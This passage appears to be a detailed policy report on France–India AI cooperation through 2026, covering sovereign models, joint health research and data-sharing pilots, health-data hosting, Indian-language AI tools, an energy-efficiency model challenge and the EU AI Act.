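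Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed at the G7 lunch that the United States lead an alliance of democracies to set rules for AI. Canada supported the idea, but the meeting produced no binding result, according to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026). Members would get better access to the best models in return for accepting American leadership, an arrangement close to the dependence Macron wants to avoid.

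A third possibility is to use China's open-weight models, which cost little and keep improving. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports that experts think erratic American export controls are making it harder for Washington to sell American AI abroad. Nobody can switch off a downloaded model, but Chinese developers can stop publishing new ones, and users have to check existing ones for censorship and security flaws. India has particular reasons for caution because it has a disputed border with China and has banned many Chinese apps.

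The middle-power argument is therefore a good case for a fallback but a poor one for full independence. France and India can keep essential services running on models that nobody abroad can withdraw, and having a credible alternative helps them negotiate better terms with American companies. But they cannot match the best models or do without American chips in the next few years.

### Do France and India share any compute, models or chips?

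The 2025 Declaration mentioned cooperation on compute and language models, but the documents from Macron's February 2026 visit do not set up a shared computing facility, a jointly owned model or a common chip project.

The clearest link between French and Indian models arose without government involvement. In May 2025 Sarvam released Sarvam-M, which it made by further training an open Mistral model in Indian languages, mathematics and programming. Combining a French base with Indian specialisation is the kind of cooperation that would make Macron's two "complementary" paths fit together. The Mistral model's licence lets anyone adapt it, so Sarvam did not need a treaty or have to ask Mistral.

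Critics in India asked why Sarvam, which the government had just chosen to build a sovereign model, had based Sarvam-M on a French one. They also pointed out that few people had downloaded Sarvam-M. Sarvam trained its 2026 models from scratch, which gave India more ownership and experience but used GPU time on abilities that Mistral's model already had. If sovereignty means ownership, Sarvam was right to start again. But adapting an open French model would have been cheaper for a country that mainly wants control and good Indian-language services.

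France and India trade hardware more than they share it. Eviden supplied the supercomputers Arka and Arunika, which India has used for weather and climate forecasts since 2024. India owns and runs them, but their processors come from AMD.

In November 2026, Mistral announced that its Asia-Pacific headquarters would be in Singapore, where staff will develop sovereign models for governments, high-tech industry and robotics, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral AI installe à Singapour son siège Asie-Pacifique, tourné vers l'IA souveraine* (2026). Singapore is a common choice for regional headquarters, and Mistral can still sell to Indian customers from there.

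## What have the joint health and research centres done so far?

France and India have gone further in joint research than in shared chips or models, and most of the institutions they have planned concern health. By late 2026, a centre for AI in health had opened in New Delhi and chosen its first project, but the other plans were still in preparation when officials last reported on them. The official documents give no budget for the centre or the other plans.

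| Project | Partners | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Indo-French Centre for AI in Health | AIIMS, Sorbonne University, Paris Brain Institute | Opened on 18 February 2026, first project chosen |
| Hospital administration project | St John's Research Institute and a French partner, probably the start-up H | Macron announced it on 19 February 2026 |
| Joint call for research projects | French National Research Agency (ANR), India's Department of Science and Technology (DST) | Terms still open in February 2026 |
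| Digital sciences centre | Inria, DST | "Establishment" announced in June 2026, no known opening |
| Health data pilot | Indian Council of Medical Research (ICMR), Health Data Hub | Launched in February 2026, no known exchange of data |

### The Indo-French Centre for AI in Health

The centre grew out of talks between AIIMS and Sorbonne University at an Indo-French conference on AI and brain health in September 2024. According to Sorbonne University's *RUSH symposium, India 2026*, the two institutions and the Paris Brain Institute signed a letter of intent in September 2025, and a memorandum of understanding followed in January 2026. Macron and India's health minister, Jagat Prakash Nadda, opened the centre a month later. NDTV reported that the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Delhi also takes part.

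Its first project, "One Brain Health", has four parts, which the Paris Brain Institute's *Inauguration of the Franco-Indian Center for AI* (2026) describes:

- developing biomarkers, or measurable signs of disease, by using AI to combine several kinds of medical data
- making brain scans affordable with AI and low-field magnetic resonance imaging (MRI)
- training researchers at an international summer school in New Delhi in 2027
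- advising governments and international bodies on brain health policy.

The work on MRI involves low-field scanners. An ordinary hospital scanner has a very strong magnet and needs a specially shielded room. A low-field scanner has a much weaker magnet, so it costs less and can be small enough to wheel to a patient's bed, but its images are blurrier. AI software can sharpen them after training on paired scans from the two types of machine, though it could also smooth away a small tumour or add a detail that isn't there. Researchers can check for these errors by scanning the same patients on both machines, and AIIMS sees enough patients to do this on a large scale.

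Gaurav, Vialle and Tesnière, three people close to the project, explain the thinking behind it in *Why artificial intelligence struggles to reach patients?*, an article for Fondation France-Asie. They argue that good algorithms often fail in real hospitals because they complicate the work, doctors don't trust them, or the hospital lacks the necessary equipment. A tool that works well in one hospital may do much worse in another with different machines and patients. This is the best scientific reason for a Franco-Indian centre, since a model that performs well in both Paris and rural India is unlikely to depend on the practices of a single hospital. The article sets out the project's aims but has no results to report yet.

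The partners do not appear to have published a budget or staff numbers, so it is hard to tell whether the centre has its own researchers or is mainly a name for projects by people who work elsewhere. Gaurav and his co-authors call it a "collaborative platform", which suggests the latter. Sorbonne's Global Health Institute, which helped set the research priorities, reports that the meetings around the opening produced a roadmap for "measurable improvements" in access to care, quality and equity, but it does not specify how to measure them.

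The summer school will be an early test of whether the centre is active. The French delegation also discussed a joint master's degree, which was still being drawn up in May 2026, according to the Paris Brain Institute.

### The hospital administration project in Bengaluru

Much less is known about the project at St John's Research Institute, which belongs to a large medical college and hospital in Bengaluru. If the French partner is the start-up H, the project probably involves AI agents that operate ordinary software by clicking and typing. Such agents could book appointments, copy details between programs or prepare insurance claims.

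This would be a sensible place to start because a mistake in a claim is less dangerous than a wrong diagnosis, and the hospital could easily measure how much time its staff save. Neither the February joint statement nor the list of outcomes from June 2026 mentions the project. It may still be active, since a company and a research institute can work together without an agreement between governments.

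### The joint research call

ANR and DST signed a memorandum of understanding in January 2024, according to India's Ministry of External Affairs. Two years later, their joint call for projects in AI and applied mathematics was still unfinished.

In a typical call of this kind, a French and an Indian team submit one proposal, both agencies assess it, and each agency pays its own country's researchers. The agencies therefore have to agree on topics, a timetable and selection rules, and each has to find the money. Neither the June 2026 outcomes nor the Innovation Roadmap of the same month mentions the call, and the ministry's brief of July 2026 refers only to the 2024 memorandum. Scientists probably still could not apply in July 2026.

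The Indo-French Centre for the Promotion of Advanced Research (CEFIPRA) has existed since 1986 and already funds joint research projects, fellowships and work with industry. The two governments could have run an AI call through CEFIPRA instead, and in the Roadmap they asked it to focus more on innovation.

### The digital sciences centre: three announcements

Inria and DST signed a letter of intent for their joint centre in February 2025 and a declaration of intent a year later. In June 2026 the two governments listed the centre's "establishment" among 13 outcomes of the leaders' meeting in Nice. PMINDIA published the list.

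The list gives little reason to think that the digital sciences centre had opened, although it uses the word "establishment". Its entry for the centre refers to no signed document, while the entry for the aeronautics training centre in Kanpur refers to a memorandum of understanding, which goes further than the letter of intent of February. The Innovation Roadmap, which the leaders adopted at the same meeting, omits the digital sciences centre. The Indian foreign ministry's July brief mentions only the February announcement and declaration, and gives no address, director or opening date.

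The centre had therefore probably not opened by July 2026, 17 months after the letter of intent. It is unclear whether it has opened since.

All three announcements came during a visit by one of the leaders. Officials need outcomes to show from such visits, and they can announce a centre faster than they can settle who pays for it, who employs the researchers and who owns their inventions. The health centre at AIIMS took about as long from first talks to opening, but it could use an existing campus and the partners' own doctors and scientists.

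### The health data pilot

The most ambitious of these projects would bring together Indian and French medical records for AI research. The French partner is the Health Data Hub (Plateforme des données de santé in French), a public body that France created by law in July 2019. It offers researchers records without patients' names. It had a budget of €20.6 million and more than 110 staff in 2025, and supported 233 research projects, according to its *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026). The Indian partner, ICMR, is India's main public body for medical research.

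The partners announced the pilot at the New Delhi summit on 19 February 2026. The Health Data Hub's *France-India* (2026) describes a plan to host Indian datasets alongside French ones on the Hub's secure platform, and researchers would use AI to study both. The partners would use the pilot to test India's Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), a design for sharing personal data with the person's consent.

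The first project would compare heart attacks in the two countries. The Indian data would come from Narayana Health, a hospital network, and the French data from e-MUST, a registry of heart attacks in the Paris region. Researchers would look for differences in risk factors and in the care patients receive.

Researchers would have to interpret any differences between the E-MUST and Narayana data carefully. E-MUST covers patients treated by emergency ambulance teams, while Narayana's data covers people who reached one of its hospitals and could pay or had insurance. A gap between the two groups might therefore reflect who is included in the data more than any difference in heart health between France and India.

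The partners announced the "launch" of the collaboration while this first project was only "under consideration". They signed their agreement three weeks later, on 12 March. ICMR's *Letter of Intent* is much more cautious than the press release:

- The two bodies will exchange good practice and train people in managing health data.
- Pilot projects "could" complement these exchanges, under separate agreements.
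- The letter does not bind either side and involves no money.
- Either side can leave with six months' notice.

In June, three months after the same letter was signed, the governments listed it among the outcomes of the Nice meeting. The Roadmap calls the pilot an "ongoing" collaboration, but in July the Indian foreign ministry still called the heart attack study a "proposed" use. There is no public sign that the partners have exchanged any data since.

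### How DEPA works

DEPA is based on the idea that people should be able to control the data that institutions hold about them. Indian banks already use a version of DEPA to share customers' financial records with lenders. India's digital health network has a similar exchange for medical records. KCDH's *NHA Perspective* summarises a talk in which a National Health Authority official described this exchange.

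Suppose a patient in Bengaluru wants a new cardiologist to see her old test results:

1. She links her records to a consent manager, a service that handles permissions on her behalf. Her digital health ID helps it to find them.
2. The cardiologist sends a request through the consent manager. It specifies which records he wants, why, and for how long.
3. The patient approves or refuses on her phone. She can also limit the request, for instance to the past two years.
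4. If she approves, the consent manager creates a digitally signed record of her permission and sends it to the hospital that holds the results.
5. The hospital checks the permission, encrypts the results and sends them to the cardiologist. The consent manager cannot read them.
6. The system logs the exchange, and the patient can withdraw her consent to any further sharing.

This suits one patient and one doctor. AI researchers need thousands of records at once, so DEPA's designers have developed another version for training AI. iSPIRT, an Indian technology think tank that promotes DEPA, recommended it for health data at an ICMR workshop in July 2026. It works roughly like this:

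1. A hospital removes names and other identifying details from a dataset and encrypts it.
2. The hospital and the AI developer sign an electronic contract that fixes the purpose and the software the developer may run.
3. A "clean room", a sealed computing environment, decrypts the data and runs only that software. Even the company operating the computers cannot look inside.
4. The developer receives the trained model and never sees the records. The software can also add statistical noise during training, which makes it harder to recover details about any one patient from the model.

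The partners have not explained which version they would use. The Roadmap, also published by PMINDIA, promises "consent-based architectures", which suggests each patient would have to agree. But the press release describes hosting whole datasets, which is closer to the version for AI training.

Whether to require consent matters a great deal for a study of heart attacks. Patients who have died cannot give consent, and leaving them out would exclude the cases researchers most need to understand. People who agree to share their data also tend to differ from those who refuse. But when a hospital shares a dataset without asking, patients have no more control over their data than before, even if their names are hidden.

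### How France gives access to health data

French researchers rarely need to ask each patient for consent before they reuse existing records. The law relies mainly on public bodies to decide which projects may go ahead, while patients generally have a right to know about the reuse of their data and to object. Health Data Hub (2024) sets out three routes for a research team:

- **Internal research** needs no formalities with the data protection authority, the CNIL.
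- **Simplified procedures** need no CNIL authorisation either, provided the project meets every condition in a standard set of rules.
- **The standard procedure** applies to everything else. An expert committee gives its opinion on the project, and the CNIL then decides whether to authorise it.

A study linking Indian records to a French registry would be unusual, so it would probably have to follow the standard procedure. Once researchers have permission, the Hub can link the datasets they need, which they then analyse on the Hub's platform.

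The French system can give researchers much more complete data, since few patients object. It also makes informing patients very important, because they cannot object to something they don't know about. The CNIL set up a working group in late 2025 to define when a research team may skip informing each patient individually.

DEPA gives patients a more direct say, but only if they understand the requests on their phones. A sick person may approve any request from a hospital. The Roadmap calls the two countries' approaches "complementary". They could be if the partners used DEPA's technology to protect the data and French-style review to judge the research, but nobody has published a plan to do this.

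### Which laws would the pilot have to satisfy?

In the letter of intent, ICMR and the Hub agree only to follow the laws that apply. They create no shared legal regime, so the heart attack study would have to satisfy both countries' rules.

The main law in France is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies alongside French rules on health data. The GDPR also protects Indian patients when the Hub processes their data, because it covers organisations in the EU wherever the people whose data they process live. The Hub will also have to adapt to the European Health Data Space, an EU system for reusing health data across borders. *Secondary use of health data*, a French government guide from G_NIUS, calls the regulation that created this system the legal foundation for changes in this field.

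In India, the main law is the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, which would allow Narayana Health to send data to France unless the Indian government restricts transfers to that country. The Act also exempts some research from its usual duties if the researchers follow set standards and do not use the data to make decisions about individuals. The study would still need ethics committee approval, and Indian health research with foreign partners normally needs government clearance.

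The Act's detailed rules came out in November 2025 but gave organisations 18 months to meet most of their duties. A project that started in 2026 would therefore have begun under a law only partly in force. G_NIUS's *Digital Health in India* advises French companies to get a legal analysis before they move data across the border.

The pilot keeps French data in France. The GDPR sets strict conditions for sending personal data to most countries outside the EU, so a platform in India would have been harder to arrange. Hosting the platform in France means that Indian data has to be sent there, even though Modi made data sovereignty one of the principles of his vision for AI.

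Federated learning could let researchers train an AI model without moving either country's records. A copy of the model trains in each country, and only the resulting model updates cross the border. PSL University reports that its AI cluster, PR[AI]RIE, signed an agreement in New Delhi with IIT Delhi and the Indian Institute of Science to work on federated AI and secure data sharing. The partners plan to comply with both the GDPR and the Indian Act and to use architectures such as DEPA. The two projects have at least one person in common. Emmanuel Bacry, the Hub's chief scientific officer, was in PSL's delegation and witnessed the Hub's letter of intent with ICMR.

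### The dispute over the Hub's American host

When the pilot began, the Hub's platform ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Storing Indian records there would have moved them out of India and onto American-owned infrastructure, even though the project was meant to support sovereignty.

The French government chose Azure in 2019 without a competitive tender, as the journalist Marchandon reported. Critics objected that this exposed the data to American laws such as the CLOUD Act. The CNIL shared this concern and refused to let the Hub keep a permanent copy of the main national health database on Azure. The database covers tens of millions of people and includes public health insurance payments for their care.

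The Hub's defenders argued that it needed strong security and large amounts of computing power on demand, and that French companies could not yet supply both. Their argument was reasonable, at least in the early years. But *Are We Ready?* (Guardans, 2026) recounts that the government promised in 2020 to leave Microsoft and then did not. In December 2023 the CNIL allowed Microsoft to host some health insurance data for a European research project. Lopez-Liguori, a member of the French parliament, protested that French companies could have done the job without the risk of foreign interference.

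With a law of May 2024, Parliament required organisations handling sensitive data to use cloud services that protect the data from access by countries outside Europe, according to ActuIA's *AI and Health Data*. The government was more than a year late with the decree needed to apply the law.

In July 2025 the Hub invited bids for an interim solution that would have held the main database while other work stayed on Azure. It also examined whether it could skip this stage. By early February 2026, an expert mission had concluded that a direct move was technically feasible. Opponents of the existing arrangement had by then also taken their case to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court.

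On 23 April 2026, the Hub chose Scaleway, a subsidiary of the French telecoms group Iliad. The Plateforme des données de santé (2026) describes a selection process that lasted two and a half months and included more than 350 technical requirements. It also presents the move as the result of a strategy that began in 2019, which understates a seven-year delay.

None of the bidders met all the requirements, and Scaleway still has to build some of the security features. Mobile Europe's *Scaleway to replace Microsoft in hosting French Health Data Hub* suggests that Scaleway did not yet hold SecNumCloud, the French security certificate for cloud services that handle critical data. Scaleway is much less exposed to American law than Microsoft because it is French-owned, but the certificate would provide an independent check.

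The Hub expects to have its own copy of the main database between late 2026 and early 2027. This should shorten researchers' wait for data, because the Hub will be able to prepare it itself. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no announcement that the copy is in place.

The change of host also does not cover the data warehouses that French hospitals run, on which the state has spent €75 million. On 26 November 2026, France's Court of Auditors acknowledged progress with the warehouses but regretted that their hosting was still not fully sovereign, according to Boero (2026), in *75 millions d'euros pour les données de santé des hôpitaux*. An Indian hospital that worked with a French one without going through the Hub would have to ask where its patients' data would be stored.

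## What became of the translation and sustainable AI projects?

By late 2026, the translation tool Macron had announced in New Delhi was a prototype for developers to adapt, and the international challenge for sustainable AI models had three winners. Neither project seems to have produced a service that many people use.

### Current AI: who pays and who decides

Current AI, the public-interest partnership behind the translation tool, started with $400 million on 11 February 2025, the second day of the Paris summit. Fortune's *France tech companies and philanthropies back 400 million foundation* (2025) lists the French government and the AI Collaborative, part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropy, among the founders. The founders hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years.

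France provided €100 million, about a quarter of the initial sum. The other funders include the Ford and MacArthur foundations, Google DeepMind and the software company Salesforce, according to The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*. None of them expects a financial return.

Fundraising appears to have slowed since the launch. In 2026 The Next Web still put the total at just over $400 million, 16 per cent of the target. It describes the money as "commitments", while the MacArthur Foundation's *New partnership to promote public interest AI* calls it an "initial investment". The difference matters because funders often pay a commitment over several years. There seems to be no public figure for how much Current AI has received or spent.

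Martin Tisné chairs Current AI and leads the AI Collaborative, one of its founding funders, which gives that funder a strong say in how Current AI is run. Ayah Bdeir, a Lebanese engineer who used to direct AI strategy at Mozilla, became chief executive in January 2026. She argues that a public alternative must match the ambition and financial scale of the dominant AI companies, but Mistral's latest share sale alone raised several times what Current AI's funders have pledged.

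Macron said France and India had "jointly launched" Current AI, but it is unclear whether India gave any money. India's main contribution is technical. Current AI's first joint project was with Bhashini, the language technology division of India's IT ministry.

### The translation device

Engineers from Current AI and Bhashini demonstrated the device in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, the day after Macron's speech. It is a small general-purpose AI computer with a microphone and a camera, though Macron had called it a tool for translation. Its makers later named it Suno Sutra (*suno* is Hindi for "listen"). Developers can load their own models onto it and write applications for it, as lead engineer Andrew Tergis explained in the session transcribed in Digital Watch's *Inclusive AI* (2026).

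The first application helps people with impaired vision find out what is around them. It handles a question in Hindi as follows:

1. The user presses a button and asks the question, and the device takes a photo.
2. A speech recognition model turns the spoken Hindi into text.
3. A translation model turns the text into English.
4. A language model works out an answer in English from the question and the photo.
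5. The translation model turns the answer into Hindi.
6. A speech model reads it aloud.

At the demonstration, the device correctly named three brands of chocolate bar on a table. All the models run on the device, so it works without an internet connection and does not have to send anyone's voice or photos to a company. Bhashini says it handles 22 languages.

The team built the prototype in five or six weeks around a Jetson, a small Nvidia computer. Tergis said the software could run on other hardware. Although the tool is meant for sovereign AI, it currently uses an American chip, as do the larger systems in both countries.

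To fit the models onto the device, Bhashini had to quantise them, which means storing their numbers less precisely. This usually reduces accuracy. Bhashini's Shalindra Pal Singh said the team had avoided any loss, but gave no test results.

Even without such a loss, errors add up because each model works on the previous one's output. If each of the five steps from speech recognition to reading aloud worked 95 per cent of the time, and failures were independent, the user would get a good answer only 77 per cent of the time. Translating through English adds other risks. The Hindi word *kal*, for example, can mean "yesterday" or "tomorrow", and the translation model has to work out which from the rest of the sentence. Bhashini's online platform can translate directly between Indian languages, according to *Digital India BHASHINI Division enables availability of advanced AI models*.

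#### Does anyone use it?

*Digital India BHASHINI Division, Current AI and Kalpa Impact launch VYOMA innovation* describes Suno Sutra as a "reference platform", meaning a design for others to build on rather than a finished product. Bdeir's reason for starting with hardware is that whoever controls a popular device gains power over the companies that write software for it, as happened with the iPhone.

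To find uses for the device, Bhashini and Current AI launched the VYOMA Innovation Challenge with Kalpa Impact, the organisation that had brought them together. They invited start-ups, researchers, students and others to write new applications or improve the hardware. The Tribune's *Digital India BHASHINI Division, Current AI and Kalpa Impact launch VYOMA Innovation* reports that they also encouraged entrants to make the device smaller and more efficient. Sustainable AI Coalition's *Vyoma Frugal AI Innovation Challenge* (2026) lists prizes of up to ₹8 million (about $83,000) and free developer kits for 20 teams.

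The organisers received 135 applications and chose ten finalists with working prototypes, according to allai.events' *VYOMA Innovation Challenge* (2026). The finalists' ideas included:

- diagnosing crop diseases offline
- checking the health of livestock
- reading documents aloud to people who cannot read
- assisting ASHA workers, the women who provide basic health services in Indian villages.

A jury was due to name four winners in New Delhi on 15 September 2026. The prototypes' intended uses are sensible for a device that works offline, but there is no public sign that any of them has gone into regular use. A clinic or farmers' group would need to know the device's price, battery life and error rate in the local language.

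### Why are Indian languages hard for AI?

The main problem is a lack of training data. People speak many Indian languages far more than they write them, and some have no standard script.

The problem is worse for languages written in several scripts. Santali, a language of eastern India, has its own alphabet, but people also write it in Bengali, Odia, Devanagari or Latin letters, which splits up the little text there is. Many models also break words in Indian scripts into more pieces than they do English words, so the same sentence takes more computing to process.

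People also mix languages. A customer may tell a bank "*Mera* account block *ho gaya*" ("My account has been blocked"), with two English words in a Hindi sentence. A model trained only on formal Hindi may misread the English words. Pronunciation and vocabulary also vary by dialect, often within a single district.

#### Collecting the missing data

Amitabh Nag, Bhashini's chief executive, told the New Delhi session that it began work in 2023 with one employee in a one-room office. Because there was too little digital text, Bhashini sent translators around the country to create some. It now covers 36 languages in text and 23 in speech, and it has digitised Bhili, a tribal language without a script of its own. Nag said there was still much to do, including teaching its models roughly 1.6 million Indian place names.

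Bhashini already has far more users than Suno Sutra. Nag said Bhashini's models run about 15 million times a day on 200 GPUs. That figure doesn't measure the number of users, and translating one spoken sentence into speech in another language normally takes three runs.

A separate effort, Project Vaani, plans to record more than 150,000 hours of speech from nearly a million people in every district of India (it counts 773), according to NITI Aayog's *This IIT Madras Initiative Is Breaking Language Barriers in AI Education*. That is about nine minutes per person, but for dialects, short recordings of many people are more useful than long recordings of a few. In September 2026, Bodhan AI, a centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, joined Nvidia and the research group AI4Bharat in releasing open models for speech, translation and text recognition in Indian languages, according to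 Free Press Journal's *Bodhan AI, IIT Madras & NVIDIA Launch Open AI Models* (2026).

More data also raises the question of who benefits. At the New Delhi session, Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for AI, said communities have an interest in having their culture represented in AI, but artists want payment or a right to refuse. She suggested letting living artists opt out and using historical material more freely, but admitted she had no full solution. Abhishek Singh, who led the organisation of the summit, thought the rules would have to differ by sector.

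#### How large is the gap?

An entrant in the sustainable AI challenge published word error rates for Mistral's speech model Voxtral Realtime in Hugging Face's *Voxtral-Mini-4B-Realtime, FP8 dynamic (Round 2)*. The rates are for two standard collections of recordings of people reading sentences aloud. Word error rate, the usual measure for speech recognition, is the number of words a model gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words the person said.

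| Language | Error rate on FLEURS | Error rate on Common Voice |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 3.0% | 6.5% |
| English | 8.9% | 15.6% |
| French | 9.5% | 11.0% |
| Hindi | 17.7% | 19.4% |

On FLEURS, the model got about one word in six wrong in Hindi, twice the rate for English. Part of the gap may come from spelling, since people write English loanwords in Hindi in several ways and only one counts as correct on the test. But the test is easier than everyday speech, because people rarely mix languages when reading a sentence aloud.

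Hindi has more data than any other Indian language, and it is the only Indian language among the 13 languages Voxtral supports. Speakers of smaller languages are worse off. Telangana Today's *Rewind* proposes judging the summit's promises by whether a childcare worker in Jharkhand can record nutrition data by voice in Santali, or an old woman in Meghalaya can use a government health scheme in Khasi. It concludes that this "hasn't arrived yet". Khasi is not among the 22 languages listed in India's constitution, and many government language projects start from that list.

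### The Coalition for Sustainable AI

France launched the Coalition for Sustainable AI at the Paris summit with the United Nations Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), and India was a founding member. At a session transcribed in Digital Watch's *Smaller Footprint Bigger Impact Building Sustainable AI for the Future* (2026), the French minister Anne Le Hénanff said the coalition had grown in a year from about 90 partners to more than 220, including 15 countries. The other partners include technology companies, energy utilities, charities and research institutes.

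The coalition wants to support research, agree on ways to measure AI's environmental impact and encourage governments and companies to act. It planned events in 2026 to introduce university researchers to funders. In New Delhi it presented the second version of a common approach to technical standards, written with the ITU and other standards bodies. Without such standards, companies can choose what to count and could, for instance, leave out the energy used to train a model.

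The Resilient AI Challenge with UNESCO came out of the summit's working group on resilience, innovation and efficiency. The French ecology ministry and the Indian power ministry led the group.

### How the Resilient AI Challenge worked

Teams had to compress one of three existing AI models so that it used less energy. The Sustainable AI Coalition's *Resilient AI Challenge* lists the models as Mistral's Voxtral Realtime for speech, Google's Gemma 4 for images and Sarvam's 30-billion-parameter model for text. The competition ran from March to June 2026, and entry was free and open to any adult or organisation.

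The organisers ranked the entries in two steps, which Sustainable AI Coalition's *FAQ Sheet* explains:

1. They tested each compressed model on a set of tasks, including some in Indian languages, and rejected it if it fell below 80 per cent of the required quality. They kept the exact tests secret, which made it harder for teams to tune their models to them.
2. They ranked the remaining models by the total energy they used on the whole set. A model that gave needlessly long answers therefore did worse.

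All entries in a category ran on the same type of GPU. Teams could not train a model further after compressing it, and they had to publish the result for anyone to use.

The quality threshold was fairly lenient, and the entrant who tested Voxtral thought it could be read in two ways. If a compressed model could make at most 25 per cent more errors than the original, its error rate in Hindi could rise from 17.7 to 22.2 per cent. If it only had to keep 80 per cent of the original's accuracy, the rate could rise to 34.2 per cent, or about one word in three. The entrant's model passed under either reading, but the rules allowed a winner to save energy partly by giving worse answers.

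The organisers announced the winners in Geneva on 8 July 2026:

| Category | Original model | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Voxtral Realtime (Mistral, France) | Military College of Telecommunication Engineering, India |
| Images | Gemma 4 (Google, United States) | LiteMind, a team from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Beijing Forestry University |
| Text | Sarvam-30b (Sarvam, India) | Wavestone, a French consultancy |

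An Indian team did best with a French model, and a French team with an Indian one. They could use these models because the developers had published the weights, as Mistral had for the model that Sarvam adapted earlier. The Chinese victory also shows that open competitions do not necessarily favour the countries that organise them.

The organisers' announcement gives no energy figures for the winners. Wavestone (2026) says its team cut "resource consumption" by 45 per cent while maintaining performance, but does not specify whether this means electricity, memory or computing time. The Sustainable AI Coalition's *Terms Resilient AI Challenge* warns that the assessment did not cover safety or suitability for real use.

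### How much energy does a smaller model save?

A model made for one task can be small because it does not have to handle others. In an earlier French competition, described in the Sustainable AI Coalition's *Frugal AI challenge*, teams had to detect illegal deforestation from sound. A model for this only has to classify whether a recording contains a chainsaw, while a general language model would need billions of parameters and would write its answer piece by piece.

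Voxtral Realtime is also specialised, since it turns speech into text, and has about four billion parameters. The challenge entrant made it cheaper to run in the following way:

1. The original model stores each parameter in 16 bits. The entrant stored most of those in its language part in 8 bits, which leaves less data to move and makes the calculations simpler.
2. Both versions then transcribed the same recordings in 13 languages on the same GPU.
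3. The original used 570.9 watt-hours of electricity and the compressed version 515.0, a saving of 9.8 per cent. The error rate in Hindi hardly changed.

A second method shrank the model more, from 8.4 to 5.3 gibibytes of memory, but saved only 3.9 per cent of the energy. The smaller model ran more slowly on this GPU, so the GPU had to work for longer. These are one person's measurements, and the entry did not win, but they show why the organisers were right to measure energy directly instead of judging models by size.

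Comparisons between different models support the same conclusion. In AI Energy Score, a public ranking, Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model used 19.1 watt-hours per 1,000 queries, 27 per cent less than the 26.1 used by Meta's older, 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. But IBM's Granite 4.0 H Tiny, also a small model, used 81.8, perhaps because the test software did not suit its unusual design.

UNESCO's assistant director-general, Tawfik Jelassi, made the much bolder claim in New Delhi that compression, specialised models and better software could cut energy use by up to 90 per cent without reducing performance. The claim draws on research that UNESCO published with University College London in July 2025. A cut that large is plausible where a small specialised model replaces a large general one, but compressing a model that is already small saves much less.

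### Can a voluntary coalition change what companies do?

Companies join the coalition voluntarily, and Le Hénanff mentioned no energy target that members must meet, so a company can support sustainable AI while its total electricity use keeps growing. The French government supports the coalition but also welcomes data centres that would use tens of terawatt-hours a year.

The organisers and their industry partners replied in New Delhi that companies will save energy out of self-interest. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, compared AI companies to utilities that turn electricity into answers. He argued that the most efficient companies will have an advantage as competition lowers prices. Abhishek Singh added that Indian taxpayers will have to fund many AI services for farming, health and education, so the government cannot afford wasteful models.

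Companies will probably reduce the energy used per answer. But if they would do so without the coalition, it is less clear what the coalition adds. Lower costs also encourage people to use AI more. A company that cuts the energy per answer by 45 per cent will use more electricity than before if its customers ask 82 per cent more questions.

The challenge also measured only the energy needed to run a model. Mensch said most of AI's carbon footprint came from training, because about ten laboratories worldwide were training very similar models. He proposed that companies publish their models so that others need not repeat the work. That would help, though it also suits Mistral, which publishes many of its own. Companies that want to sell exclusive access to the best model have a strong reason not to publish theirs.

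Mensch proposed that governments use their AI purchases to press suppliers harder on sustainability. France and India could, for example, require bidders to report energy use under the coalition's standards and give better scores to efficient models. Telangana Today similarly proposes tying public contracts to how well an AI system works in the languages people speak.

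## Do French and Indian rules for AI fit together?

French and Indian rules for AI rarely contradict each other, mainly because India has few binding ones. A company that meets the European requirements will usually have little extra to do in India. Macron promised in New Delhi to "shape the rules of the game" with allies such as India, but France can do little by itself to bring the two systems closer. The EU makes most of the AI rules that bind France, and India is still deciding whether to pass a law on AI.

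### How the EU AI Act works

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and it applies directly in France without needing a French law. It also covers companies anywhere in the world that put AI on the EU market, as the law firm Cooley points out, so an Indian developer that sells in France has the same duties as a French one. The Act does not cover systems used only for defence or national security.

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk:

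- unacceptable: the Act bans a few practices, such as treating people worse because of a score for their social behaviour. Police may not identify people by their faces in public in real time, except in cases such as the search for a kidnapped child.
- high: developers may sell the system only if they meet a long list of requirements.
- limited: people must be able to tell that they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake.
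- minimal: everything else, such as spam filters, has almost no duties.

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the uses, and medical devices and machinery among the products. The developer of a high-risk system has to manage risks, train the system on suitable data, keep technical records, let a person oversee the system and make it accurate and secure. Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

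Borderline cases are common. An AI tool that only sorts job applications by date, for example, may fall outside the high-risk category even though recruitment is on the list. The European Commission has drafted guidelines on how to classify systems, according to the law firm Paul Weiss.

#### General-purpose models

The developer of a general-purpose model, such as Mistral's, cannot foresee everything its customers will do with it. The Act therefore regulates the model itself as well as the systems built on it. Since August 2025, developers have had to:

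- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do
- have a policy for respecting EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data.

Developers who publish a model's weights under a free licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

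Mistral's largest models probably exceed the threshold, while Sarvam's are far below it. Training takes roughly six calculations for each parameter in use, for every word or part of a word in the training text. Sarvam's largest model uses about 10 billion parameters at a time, so reaching the threshold would have required about 160 trillion words or parts of words, several times more than developers are known to use. If both companies offered their models in Europe, the strictest rules would probably apply only to the French company.

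#### What changed in July 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act just before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Existing bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
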